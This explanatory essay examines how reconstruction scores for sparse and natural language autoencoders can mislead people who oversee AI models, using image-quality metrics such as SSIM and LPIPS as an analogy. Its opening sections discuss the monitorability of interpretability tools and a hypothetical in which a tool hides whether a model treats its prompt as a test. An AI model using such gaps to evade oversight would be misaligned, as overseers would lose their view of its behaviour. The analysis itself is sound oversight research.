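# Reconstruction fidelity scores as interpretability metrics and how they mislead

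## What reconstruction scores measure and why interpretability uses them

Interpretability is machine learning research that aims to explain what a trained neural network computes in terms a person can read and check. For language models, much of this work starts from activations. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), passing each one through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes at one layer and one token position. The vector has a few hundred entries in small models and several thousand in large ones, and the numbers have no obvious meaning on their own.

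One family of interpretability tools converts an activation into a more readable form, then tries to rebuild the activation from it. A reconstruction score measures how closely the rebuilt vector matches the original. Researchers use these scores to train and compare tools, and sometimes treat a high score as a reason to trust the readable form. That last use matters most to an overseer, a person or system that must judge from evidence what a model is doing and whether it is safe. An overseer relies on the readable form and has little use for the rebuilt vector, so the score gives only indirect evidence about the output the overseer reads.

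### Sparse autoencoders

These tools descend from the autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input from an intermediate code. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains that copying would be trivial if the code were as large as the input and could take any form. Designers therefore restrict the code, traditionally by making it smaller, so that the network has to find a concise description of the input.

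A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a code much larger than the input but lets only a few of its entries differ from zero at once. The motive is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, by giving each concept a direction and using only a few directions at a time. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a test suite for SAEs, give the standard form. For an activation x, the encoder computes a code z and the decoder computes a rebuilt activation r:

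z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

r = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and each latent has its own direction, a column of W_dec, so that r is a weighted sum of the directions of whichever latents are active, plus a constant. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Training minimises

‖x − r‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of z)

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for a shorter list of latents. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each activation.

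Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of this kind on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. One latent responded mainly to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which that latent was active. Results like this help explain why the method caught on. But a latent is a unit of the SAE, while a feature, as this field uses the word, is a concept that the model itself represents, and the loss has no term that makes latents match features. A person or a second model labels the latents after training, by reading the texts on which each one is most active and writing down what those texts have in common. The loss does not include these labels, so shuffling them would not change the reconstruction score.

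### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses ordinary English as the code. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation, inserted into a fixed prompt in place of a word's embedding, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor, which is cut off after the layer under study, reads those paragraphs without the activation. It then applies a learned linear map and offset to its last activation to output a vector.

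Plain copies do not work, because the verbalizer has not been trained to read an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Training therefore begins with a supervised warm start. The researchers cut snippets of text at random points and prompted another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to list the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce that list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness", since it asks Claude to imagine another model's processing. The verbalizer is therefore first trained on explanations that Claude guessed from the text, without access to the activation.

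Reinforcement learning follows. The verbalizer samples explanations for each activation, the reconstructor rebuilds a vector from each explanation, and the verbalizer's reward is the negative squared error. (For the published open-model NLAs, the algorithm compares several explanations of the same activation.) Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains on the same explanations by ordinary regression. A further penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from the style it learned in the warm start. On the scale defined below, where 1 is perfect, the warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4 and the finished NLAs in the paper reach 0.6 to 0.8. This training takes a lot of computation. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors.

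The objective does not require the text to be readable or related to the activation's content. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text while their scores rose. The readable English comes from the warm start and the drift penalty. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, point to another degenerate solution, in which the verbalizer repeats the passage that produced the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did see explanations that quote the context, but their explanations were under 500 tokens, too short to copy a full training passage. These problems also matter outside research. Bazzani and Mossing describe NLAs as common in audits of models before release, and cite Anthropic's use of them during the training of Claude Opus 4.8.

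### Squared error, cosine and variance explained

Write x for an original activation, r for the rebuilt one and m for the mean of all activations in the evaluation data. The mean squared error (MSE) is

MSE = average over tokens of ‖x − r‖²

where ‖x − r‖² is the sum of the squared differences between entries. Some researchers also divide by the number of entries, which makes the error look 512 times smaller for a vector of 512 entries and changes nothing else. Even without that trap, a raw MSE is hard to read, because it depends on how large the activations are to begin with.

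Cosine similarity compares directions only:

cos(x, r) = (x · r) / (‖x‖ ‖r‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. For two vectors of length 1, ‖x − r‖² = 1 + 1 − 2(x · r) = 2(1 − cos), so squared error and cosine similarity are equivalent measures. NLA training rescales activations to a common length, so Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) write the reward as −2(1 − cos) in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. The reward is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, −2 for a vector at right angles and −4 for one in the opposite direction. Denamganaï (2026) points out in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that this score discards the length of the reconstruction. If the length of an activation carried information, the score would not register its loss.

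The usual headline figure is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖x − r‖²) / (average of ‖x − m‖²)

The denominator is the error of a tool that ignores its input and returns the mean every time. A tool that does no better than this scores 0, a perfect one scores 1, and a worse one goes below zero. (Loss recovered, which measures how well the model still predicts text when rebuilt activations replace the originals, is a score of a different kind.)

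FVE weights every direction by how much the activations vary along it. Suppose activations have only two axes, with variance 9 on the first and variance 1 on the second. A tool reconstructs the first axis exactly and replaces the second with its mean. Its error is 0 + 1 and the total variance is 9 + 1, so its FVE is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. This score doesn't depend on what information the second axis carries. If the first axis tracked the topic of the text and the second held the only information about whether the model treats its prompt as a test, the tool would lose all of that information and still score 0.9. A tool that kept the second axis and lost the first would score 0.1. Real activations rarely split this neatly, but the same arithmetic applies with thousands of axes.

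### One name, several formulas

Some published figures for "explained variance" use a different formula from the one above. Stefan Heimersheim, a researcher at Apollo Research, discovered this after a comparison between figures from the formula above and figures from the SAEBench software made no sense. The software divided each token's squared error by that token's squared distance from the mean, then averaged the ratios. For example, suppose two tokens each have squared error 1, and their squared distances from the mean are 100 and 2. Dividing the sums, as in the standard formula, gives 1 − 2/102 = 0.98, while averaging the ratios gives 1 − (0.01 + 0.5)/2 = 0.745. The second method gives much more weight to tokens near the mean, and Heimersheim could not find a natural quantity that it corresponds to. A third version computes the fraction separately for each dimension, then averages over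 dimensions. In the two-axis example above, the same tool scores 0.5 with this version and 0.9 with the standard formula.

The mix-up had already affected one of Heimersheim's own results. Heimersheim had tested how much variance simple clustering explains by replacing each activation with the centre of one cluster, which amounts to an SAE with an L0 of 1. In what Heimersheim calls a weekend experiment on a small model, clustering initially appeared to explain up to 90% of the variance, which only SAEs with more than 100 active latents matched. Most of this apparent advantage came from comparing figures computed under two definitions, and a smaller part from failing to subtract the mean. After both errors were corrected, clustering explained 72 to 87%, about level with plain SAEs and behind the better ones. Heimersheim also found the first two definitions roughly proportional across a set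 of SAEs, so rankings within one definition are probably sound, but comparing figures from different papers requires care.

The corrected numbers also give some idea of how good an FVE of 0.8 is, at least in that model, because a method that assigns each activation to one of a few thousand bins can reach that score.

NLA papers add other variants. Blasi Núñez and colleagues, who apply one NLA to several modified versions of a model, compute the denominator once, from the original model on neutral prompts, and keep it fixed. This makes their figures comparable with each other but less comparable with those in other papers. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses a cosine instead of variance. It computes the cosine after centring and rescales it as (cos − floor)/(1 − floor), so that chance performance is 0 and a perfect match is 1.

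Some correction of this kind is necessary because a raw cosine can be high even when a tool improves little on a constant guess. When all activations have length 1 and their mean is m, their variance is 1 − ‖m‖². If they mostly point the same way, so that the mean has length 0.9, the variance is only 0.19. A tool with an FVE of 0.7 then has an average squared error of 0.057 and, if its reconstructions also have length 1, an average cosine of 0.97. A constant guess in the direction of the mean would average 0.9. If the mean has length 0.5, the same FVE gives an average cosine of 0.89, and the constant guess averages 0.5. The second tool has the lower cosine but improves on the constant guess by 0.39, compared with 0.07 for the first.

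### From the score to the overseer

Researchers rely on reconstruction, despite the many ways it can go wrong, mainly because nobody has labels for what an activation means. People can check an image classifier's answers because they know which pictures show cats, but they have no comparable answer key for the inside of a language model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language announcement of the method, explains that the researchers can't check an explanation directly, so they count it as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues give the same reason for using reconstruction to evaluate SAEs. The original activation is also always available, for any model, layer or text, and comparing two vectors takes very little computation.

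Researchers have few alternatives to reconstruction scores. They can train a model to answer questions about activations, but only where they already know the answers from the surrounding text, and the model may not generalise beyond those cases. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working and found nothing satisfactory. Their main candidate, the total information in the autoencoder and the data, did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. They relied instead on inspecting latents by hand, counting how often latents fire, testing on toy models with known features, and reconstruction error. They wanted to explain what a layer does, so they reasoned that reconstruction error ought to be low. This makes low error necessary for a good decomposition, but does not establish how many bad decompositions also have low error.

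To get from a high score to a claim about oversight takes a longer argument, which papers seldom write out in full. It has three premises:

1. A good reconstruction shows that the tool's output contains the activation's information.
2. Information that the output contains is information that the output correctly describes.
3. A correct description tells an overseer what matters.

The first is the safest. An NLA's reconstructor receives only the text, and without it could do no better than a constant guess, so any FVE above zero proves that the text carries some information about the activation. It doesn't show how much information or which part. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and as the two-axis example shows, that percentage reveals little about what is missing.

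Šekrst and Geld criticize the second premise. They argue that reconstruction requires the text to identify the activation, and a text can do this while wrongly explaining what the activation does. Similarly, a library shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. The problem is starker for SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues note that an SAE with unlimited latents and an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct perfectly, presumably by keeping one latent for each possible activation, and give no insight into the model. Yet Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) write in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that SAE evaluation fundamentally assumes that strong reconstruction implies a meaningful decomposition. NLA explanations make false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which the premise also has to account for, even though it initially seems more plausible for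 NLAs because they reconstruct activations from the explanations themselves, whereas SAEs don't use their labels in reconstruction.

The third premise can fail even when every sentence of a description is true, because much of what an activation encodes concerns the topic, grammar and format of the passage, which an overseer with the transcript can already see. Denamganaï adds that overseers often need to choose between two accounts of a model's behaviour that differ in one detail. NLA training scores each explanation against a single target activation and does not test whether the explanation would rule out the false account.

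## Squared error and structural similarity in image quality assessment

Image researchers learned decades before interpretability researchers that a small error does not guarantee a useful result. Compression, transmission and editing alter pictures, and engineers want to measure how much worse a picture looks afterwards. In full-reference assessment, a metric compares the altered picture with an original that is treated as perfect. Reconstruction scores work the same way, with the original activation as the reference. But image researchers have a large advantage because they can ask people how good the pictures look, a check that does not depend on any formula.

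### Human opinion as the ground truth

*Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Bovik and colleagues, 2004) treats human judgment as the only "correct" measure of quality for pictures that people will look at. Automatic metrics exist because asking people is slow and expensive.

Their paper, which introduced the structural similarity index (SSIM), also shows how researchers collect such judgments. They compressed 29 colour photographs to many quality levels with JPEG and JPEG2000, which gave them 344 images. Between 13 and 25 people rated each image on a continuous scale with five labelled regions, from "Bad" to "Excellent". The researchers standardised each person's ratings so that harsh and generous raters counted alike. They then rescaled the ratings to run from 1 to 100, removed outliers and averaged the rest to get each image's mean opinion score. The standard deviation of the ratings for a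 single image was 6.65 points on average.

Mean opinion scores have their own limits. Wang and colleagues note that the same person will rate an image differently under different instructions, and most of their raters were male college students. The ratings also come from people with no particular use for the picture, whereas a radiologist might accept an ugly scan if it shows the tumour.

To test a metric, researchers compare its ordering of the images with the raters' ordering, usually by Spearman's rank correlation:

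ρ = 1 − 6 · (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of images and d is the difference between an image's rank under the metric and its rank under human opinion. Identical orderings give 1 and reversed orderings give −1. With five images, a metric that swaps two adjacent images and ranks the rest correctly scores 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

### What squared error assumes

Perhaps the oldest image metric is the same mean squared error that interpretability researchers use, with pixel values in place of activation entries and an average over pixels. Image researchers often convert it to the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for pixel values from 0 to 255 is

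PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

An MSE of 100 corresponds to a PSNR of about 28 decibels. Ranking images from highest to lowest PSNR gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest MSE.

Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, explain why engineers like squared error. It has no parameters and requires only one multiplication and two additions per pixel. It is convex and differentiable, so minimisation problems often have an exact solution. When several independent sources of noise damage a signal in turn, their squared errors add up, so an engineer can tell how much each stage contributed. It is also widely used, which makes new results easy to compare with old ones. These are good reasons, but they all concern the engineer's convenience rather than the viewer. Gauss, who introduced the measure, had himself called it arbitrary in relation to the actual loss.

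Anyone who uses MSE to judge fidelity also takes on some assumptions about the signal. Wang and Bovik list four:

1. The arrangement of the pixels does not matter. Shuffling both images in the same way leaves the MSE unchanged.
2. The relation between the error and the image does not matter. A given error pattern costs the same whichever picture it lands on.
3. The signs of the errors do not matter.
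4. Every pixel matters equally.

For human vision, all four are false. Adding 20 to every pixel makes a photograph slightly brighter, while randomly adding 20 to some pixels and subtracting it from others covers the photograph in noise, yet both changes have an MSE of 400. The position of an error also matters, since noise of uniform strength looks severe on smooth areas such as a face and almost disappears in patterned ones.

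Wang and Bovik's best-known demonstration uses a photograph of Einstein. They distorted it in six ways, adjusting each distortion until the MSE was between 306 and 313. The brightened version and the contrast-stretched version still look good, but the versions with noise, blur or heavy JPEG compression look clearly degraded. When they shifted the whole photograph slightly to one side, the MSE rose to about 870, though a viewer would hardly notice any loss of quality.

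An image with a million pixels can be treated as a point in a million-dimensional space, where all images with the same MSE relative to an original lie on a sphere around it. MSE determines the sphere's radius but not where on the sphere an image lies, and that position determines how the image looks.

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) has the same problem. When researchers compare several tools on the same activations, the denominator of FVE is the same for each tool, so FVE ranks them exactly as squared error does. It also relies on the same four assumptions, applied to vector entries instead of pixels. Some of these assumptions may do less harm with activations than with images, but the formula itself gives no reason to think so.

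### How SSIM works

SSIM is based on the idea that human vision mainly extracts the shapes of objects in a scene. Lighting affects a photograph's brightness and contrast but not those shapes, so a metric should treat a change in lighting as mild and a loss of pattern as serious. Wang, Bovik and Sheikh (2005), in *Structural Similarity Based Image Quality Assessment*, add that a simple adjustment almost fully restores a contrast-stretched picture, whereas blur and heavy compression permanently destroy some of the information.

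The metric compares small patches taken from the same place in the two images. Write μx and μy for the mean pixel values of the two patches, σx and σy for their standard deviations, and σxy for their covariance, which is positive when the two patches get lighter and darker in the same places. SSIM is the product of three terms:

luminance: l = (2μxμy + C1) / (μx² + μy² + C1)

contrast: c = (2σxσy + C2) / (σx² + σy² + C2)

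structure: s = (σxy + C3) / (σxσy + C3)

The luminance term is 1 when the patches are equally bright and falls as their means move apart. The contrast term does the same for the standard deviations. The structure term is nearly the ordinary correlation coefficient between the patches, so it can be negative. The constants stop the fractions from misbehaving when their denominators come close to zero. For pixel values from 0 to 255 the usual choices are C1 = (0.01 × 255)² ≈ 6.5, C2 = (0.03 × 255)² ≈ 58.5 and C3 = C2/2. With this choice of C3, the contrast and structure terms multiply out to a single fraction:

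c · s = (2σxy + C2) / (σx² + σy² + C2)

The structural similarity computation slides an 11-by-11-pixel window across the image, giving more weight to pixels near the window's centre, and averages the results. Identical images score 1.

Take a patch with mean 100 and standard deviation 5, and damage it in two ways that both have an MSE of 100. A uniform shift adds 10 to every pixel. The mean becomes 110, while the standard deviation stays at 5 and the covariance stays at 25, so contrast and structure are both 1. Only luminance changes:

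l = (2 × 100 × 110 + 6.5) / (100² + 110² + 6.5) ≈ 0.995

Noise of plus or minus 10, uncorrelated with the patch and averaging zero, leaves the mean at 100, so luminance is 1. The covariance is still 25, but the variance of the damaged patch rises from 25 to 125:

c · s = (2 × 25 + 58.5) / (25 + 125 + 58.5) ≈ 0.52

SSIM is therefore about 0.995 for the shift and 0.52 for the noise. The score for the noise also depends on the patch. If the original had a standard deviation of 50, the same noise would give an SSIM of 0.98, which matches the observation that noise is harder to see in textured regions.

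Wang and Bovik report both metrics for the Einstein photograph:

| Version of the photograph | MSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift | 309 | 0.987 |
| Contrast stretch | 306 | 0.928 |
| Impulse noise (scattered bad pixels) | 313 | 0.730 |
| Blur | 308 | 0.641 |
| JPEG compression | 309 | 0.580 |
| Gaussian noise | 309 | 0.576 |
| Small clockwise rotation | 577 | 0.551 |
| Slight zoom out | 694 | 0.505 |
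| Small shift to the left | 873 | 0.399 |

Among the six versions with equal MSE, SSIM separates the good-looking pictures from the damaged ones. It performs less well in the last three rows, which are discussed further below.

Hand-picked examples like these don't show how far apart the two metrics can get, so Wang and colleagues searched for extreme cases. They began with a noisy picture of a boat that had an MSE of 2,500 and an SSIM of 0.30, then changed its pixels step by step to raise or lower the SSIM while holding the MSE fixed. The upward search ended at an SSIM of 0.93 with the original's local detail well preserved, while the downward search ended at −0.54 with light and dark reversed in places. The search itself needs no human ratings, but someone has to look at the two final pictures to judge which metric was wrong.

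### The 2004 test

On the 344 compressed images, SSIM had a rank correlation of 0.963 with mean opinion scores, compared with 0.901 for PSNR. SSIM did better than PSNR on each compression method separately, with rank correlations of 0.973 against 0.893 on the JPEG images and 0.955 against 0.906 on the JPEG2000 images. After Wang and colleagues fitted a curve from each metric to the opinion scale, the ordinary correlations were 0.967 for SSIM and 0.905 for PSNR, and the typical prediction errors were 5.1 and 8.5 points. SSIM also beat the Sarnoff model, an established metric that simulates human vision, which had a rank correlation of 0.947.

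The improvement is real, but PSNR still ordered the compressed photographs much as people do, even though the Einstein photographs show that it does not distinguish a brighter picture from a ruined one. This is likely because the test contained no brightness shifts. Every image had been compressed, and more compression both increases squared error and makes the picture look worse.

The constants also matter. The universal quality index, an earlier version of SSIM, has the same three terms but sets C1, C2 and C3 to zero. Its rank correlation on the same images was 0.863, lower than PSNR's. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to nearly flat regions, where the denominator of the contrast term approaches zero and the score becomes unstable. They call their chosen values for the constants "somewhat arbitrary", though small changes to them had little effect.

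### How different SSIM is from squared error

Dosselmann and Yang (2009), in *A comprehensive assessment of the structural similarity index*, argue that SSIM is much closer to MSE than its reputation suggests. Their starting point is algebra. The squared error within a patch splits into a part due to brightness and a part due to pattern:

MSE = (μx − μy)² + σx² + σy² − 2σxy

SSIM uses the same means, variances and covariance, so either score can be computed from the other once the means and variances are known. Dosselmann and Yang derive the general conversion with the constants left out. It becomes very simple when the two patches are equally bright, and in that case the constant can stay in:

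SSIM = 1 − MSE / (σx² + σy² + C2)

For the noisy patch above, this gives 1 − 100/208.5 ≈ 0.52, as before. The expression has the same form as FVE, except that SSIM divides patch by patch before averaging, much as the SAEBench software did token by token. Local division can change a ranking, while FVE's single division for the whole data set cannot.

Dosselmann and Yang also compared the two metrics by experiment. They took 15 standard test images and made five sets of ten damaged versions of each, using noise, blur, compression, sharpening and coarser grey levels. Across the 75 sets, the rank correlation between SSIM and MSE averaged 0.91 and ranged from 0.64 to 1. But the amount of damage varied widely, from a 3-by-3 blur to a 49-by-49 one. Any two reasonable metrics would agree on most of those comparisons, so the 0.91 average is weaker evidence of equivalence than it seems. The algebra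 does not make the metrics equivalent either, because the conversion needs the local variances, which are what SSIM adds to squared error. Adding them can make a large difference. The boat pictures all have the same MSE, but their SSIM scores range from −0.54 to 0.93.

Dosselmann and Yang make a stronger argument by turning the equal-error demonstration against SSIM. They produced five versions of another test photograph with nearly equal SSIM, between 0.45 and 0.50. Two are noisy but fairly clear, and the other three, which are blurred or compressed, look much worse. They also found that the Einstein example is fragile, because somewhat more noise in one version or somewhat less blur in another makes SSIM rank the noisy picture below pictures that look worse. They report a modest gap between SSIM and PSNR in opinion studies too. *A statistical evaluation of recent full reference image quality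 assessment algorithms* (Sheikh, Sabir and Bovik, 2006) tested ten metrics on 779 images with five types of distortion. Dosselmann and Yang quote correlations from this study of 0.939 for SSIM and 0.871 for PSNR.

### Dark regions, colour and small shifts

Despite these criticisms, SSIM became a standard tool. Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity*, describe it as very widely used, including for judging compression, where it continues to have a role. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller (2020), in *Understanding SSIM*, report that the original paper had been cited over 20,000 times and complain that few people had examined the formula closely. They analyze it term by term and look for pictures that expose each weakness.

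The luminance term exaggerates differences near black. Hardly anyone could tell a uniform black image from one whose pixels all have the value 2, yet the term equals 6.5/(4 + 6.5) ≈ 0.62 for this pair. For the same difference near white, it is more than 0.999. SSIM's designers had connected this term with Weber's law, which holds that people notice relative rather than absolute changes in brightness. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller reply that the law describes how a spot stands out against its background within one picture and does not cover comparisons between two pictures.

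Very fine patterns cause a different failure. A checkerboard of single black and white pixels can look plain grey from a normal distance, but its SSIM against plain grey is about 0.004. In a more realistic case, Nilsson and Akenine-Möller added 6 to alternate pixels of a photograph and subtracted 6 from the rest, then made a second copy with the signs swapped. They could see little or no difference between the copies, but SSIM rated them as very dissimilar, with negative values at many pixels.

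SSIM also makes the opposite error, giving high scores to images with visible damage. It normally works on a greyscale version of the image, so it misses colour changes that leave the grey level the same. In one of their examples, a red door and its window shutters change visibly and still score well. The mechanism that lets SSIM handle texture correctly also gives high scores to noise near a strong edge, because the edge raises the local variance and with it the denominator.

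Nilsson and Akenine-Möller made these judgments largely by eye on a calibrated monitor, without a panel of raters. The black image and the checkerboard are clear enough without one, but some of their judgments about complex photographs are more debatable. They also do not show how often such cases arise in ordinary use.

SSIM's sensitivity to small movements is easier to establish, since its own designers report it. In the table above, the Einstein photograph scores 0.399 when moved slightly to the left and 0.580 when badly compressed. Wang and Bovik accept that this contradicts the idea behind the metric, because moving a picture a little leaves every object in it intact. They developed CW-SSIM, which compares wavelet coefficients (records of patterns at different scales and orientations) and is less sensitive to a consistent displacement. With CW-SSIM, the moved photograph scores 0.933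 and the compressed one 0.633. They also matched 2,430 shifted, resized, rotated and blurred images of digits to ten templates. Matching by MSE chose the wrong digit 40.4% of the time, compared with 2.3% for CW-SSIM.

This tolerance isn't always an improvement. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller point out that a game designer usually wants edges exactly where they were designed to be, so a metric that forgives small displacements would miss errors that matter. Whether a displacement counts as damage depends on what the picture is for, which can't be determined by a formula computed from the two images alone.

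### Where squared error is good enough

MSE remains in use partly because many practical comparisons cover a narrow range of conditions. Huynh-Thu and Ghanbari (2008), in *Scope of validity of PSNR in image/video quality assessment*, found that PSNR is a valid measure of video quality when the content and type of compression are fixed, but that its correlation with human opinion drops sharply when the content changes. Korhonen and You, in *Peak signal-to-noise ratio revisited*, attribute much of PSNR's poor performance to a systematic shift from one piece of content to another. They found that PSNR can perform about as well as more complex metrics, and sometimes better, when the content is fixed and the distortions are typical.

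To illustrate such a shift, suppose three versions of a portrait have opinion scores of 80, 60 and 40 and PSNRs of 40, 36 and 32 decibels. Three versions of a forest scene have the same opinion scores but PSNRs of 32, 28 and 24, because the leaves hide much of the error. Within each scene, PSNR ranks the versions in the same order as opinion. Across all six images, its Pearson correlation with opinion is only 0.63, and a PSNR of 32 could mean either a poor portrait or an excellent forest. An engineer tuning a compressor on one scene would not notice the problem, but a minimum of 35 decibels for all pictures would exclude every version of the forest.

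The other serious defence of MSE is that it is convex, which makes it easier to optimise than SSIM. But the choice of target visibly affects the result. Wang and Bovik describe an experiment that used two linear filters to restore a blurred, noisy photograph. The filter that minimises squared error reaches an MSE of 1,064 and an SSIM of 0.35. The filter built to maximise SSIM reaches 1,116 and 0.38, and its picture looks crisper. In this case, optimising for SSIM was manageable and took a similar amount of computation. Wang and Bovik still do not recommend abandoning MSE, and suggest judging new algorithms by several criteria.

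### What happens with new kinds of damage

Wang and colleagues warned in 2004 that metrics that work well on one type of distortion get much worse on a mixture, and they called tests across images and distortions critical. Their own large test covered only two types, both from compression. *Image database TID2013* describes a later database that made a much broader test possible. It contains 3,000 images, made by applying 24 types of distortion at five strengths to 25 originals, and mean opinion scores from 985 experiments with volunteers in five countries.

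On this collection SSIM's advantage disappears. The database's page, *Tampere Image Database 2013 TID2013, version 1.0*, lists a rank correlation with human opinion of 0.637 for SSIM and 0.640 for plain PSNR, compared with 0.963 and 0.901 in the 2004 test. The formulas were the same in both tests, but the images were distorted in different ways. One of the added distortions is noise that is stronger in the colour components than in the brightness, which a greyscale metric will mostly miss. Better metrics existed by then. The highest on the list reaches 0.851, and a variant listed as MSSIM reaches 0.787. Metrics that compare images by their activations in a trained network came later.

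A correlation with human opinion therefore depends on both the metric and the set of distortions. The 2004 result was sound for compressed photographs and became misleading only when people read it as a general fact about SSIM. Interpretability tools raise the same problem because they damage activations in different ways. A sparse autoencoder loses whatever its few active latents fail to cover, while a natural language autoencoder loses whatever a few paragraphs of English leave out. A reconstruction score could rank sparse autoencoders of one design sensibly and still mislead when used to compare the two methods. Image researchers discovered the problem by collecting new ratings for new kinds of damage, which interpretability researchers cannot easily do.

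## Learned perceptual metrics and the trade-off between accuracy and realism

SSIM's designers decided by hand which image properties matter to human vision. Later researchers relied more on features learned by neural networks. A learned perceptual metric passes two images through a trained network and compares the resulting activations instead of the pixels.

### Comparing images by their activations

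The best-known of these metrics is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It uses a network that has already learned to name the objects in photographs, such as AlexNet or VGG. At each layer, the network computes a vector of activations for every position in the image. LPIPS rescales these vectors to length 1, takes the difference between the two images at each position, multiplies each entry of the difference by a weight and sums the squares. It then averages over positions and adds up the layers:

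d = sum over layers of (average over positions of ‖w ⊙ (a − b)‖²)

In this formula, a and b are the rescaled vectors from the two images, w holds the weights, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Suppose the vectors at one position are (3, 4) and (4, 3). Rescaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and with all weights equal to 1 the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The cosine between the vectors is 0.96, so this distance equals 2(1 − cos). Without its weights, LPIPS is therefore the same kind of score that researchers use to train natural language autoencoders (NLAs).

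The weights come from human judgments. Zhang and colleagues showed people a small image patch and two altered versions of it and asked which version was closer to the original. Their dataset, BAPPS, contains 484,000 such choices. It covers 425 kinds of artificial distortion and the outputs of real programs for deblurring, colouring, frame interpolation and super-resolution (enlarging an image and filling in the missing detail).

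A metric's score is the share of people who agree with its choice. If four out of five people choose the left patch, a metric that also chooses it scores 0.8. A randomly chosen person would average 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, because that person is sometimes in the minority. A metric can therefore score higher than the human figure. Choosing by coin toss would average 0.5.

Across all the test sets, people scored 73.9%, squared pixel error 63.2% and SSIM 63.1%. The LPIPS versions that learn only the weights scored 69.2 to 70.0%, which closes more than half the gap between pixel error and people. Most of this gain doesn't depend on the human judgments, because the same networks with all weights equal scored 67.0 to 68.9%. An untrained network with random connections scored 64.3%. SSIM did poorly partly because the dataset includes shifts and warps, which it was not designed to handle.

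Zhang and colleagues also retrained the whole network on the human judgments. Agreement with those judgments rose on the kinds of distortion used in training, from 79.4 to 81.4% for VGG. But it fell for all three networks on the outputs of real programs, which are the cases that matter in practice, though for VGG only from 64.1 to 64.0%.

These results are mildly encouraging for reconstruction scores in interpretability, because they show that distances between activations can carry meaningful information. But LPIPS uses those distances to compare images, and people can check the results. It is also unclear how much the result depends on the quality of the network. Zhang and colleagues found that networks with better features for recognising objects tended to make better metrics. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later evidence that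 this relation can be reversed, and questions whether a similarity metric needs deep features at all.

### Texture

LPIPS still compares images position by position. If a restored photograph shows a lawn with every blade of grass in a new place, people hardly notice, but the LPIPS error is large. *Image Quality Assessment: Unifying Structure and Texture Similarity* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a picture of grass, a JPEG-compressed copy, and a different sample of the same grass. People prefer the new sample, but PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and five other metrics rate the compressed copy higher.

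Their alternative, DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity), also starts from VGG, where each channel of a layer produces a map of activations across the image. DISTS compares corresponding maps from the two images using two terms based on SSIM, each computed over the whole map instead of a small window. The texture term compares the maps' means and has the form of SSIM's luminance term. The structure term uses the maps' variances and covariance and has the form of SSIM's combined contrast and structure fraction.

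The final distance is 1 minus a weighted sum of these terms over all the maps. Rearranging the grass barely affects a map's mean, so the texture term changes little, while the structure term still penalises changes in layout. Training sets the weights so that the distance matches human quality ratings and stays small between two crops of the same texture.

To check that the means capture texture, the researchers started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until 1,475 means matched those of a texture photograph. The results looked much like the originals. They also asked ten people to rank altered versions of ten textures. DISTS had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the human rankings, compared with 0.39 for LPIPS and 0.31 for SSIM. This dataset is small and the researchers built it themselves, but DISTS also came first on an independent collection of synthetic textures, with 0.92 compared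 with 0.66 for LPIPS and 0.62 for SSIM. On BAPPS, it roughly equalled LPIPS without training on that dataset.

The improvement depends on a judgment that the exact position of each blade of grass doesn't matter. That is reasonable for a holiday photograph, but not for an aerial survey meant to locate individual plants.

### Images restored by generative models

Generative models can damage a restored image in a new way, by adding false detail. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to produce images and a second to distinguish them from real photographs. When researchers use a GAN for restoration, the first network learns to add detail that looks natural, whether or not it was in the scene.

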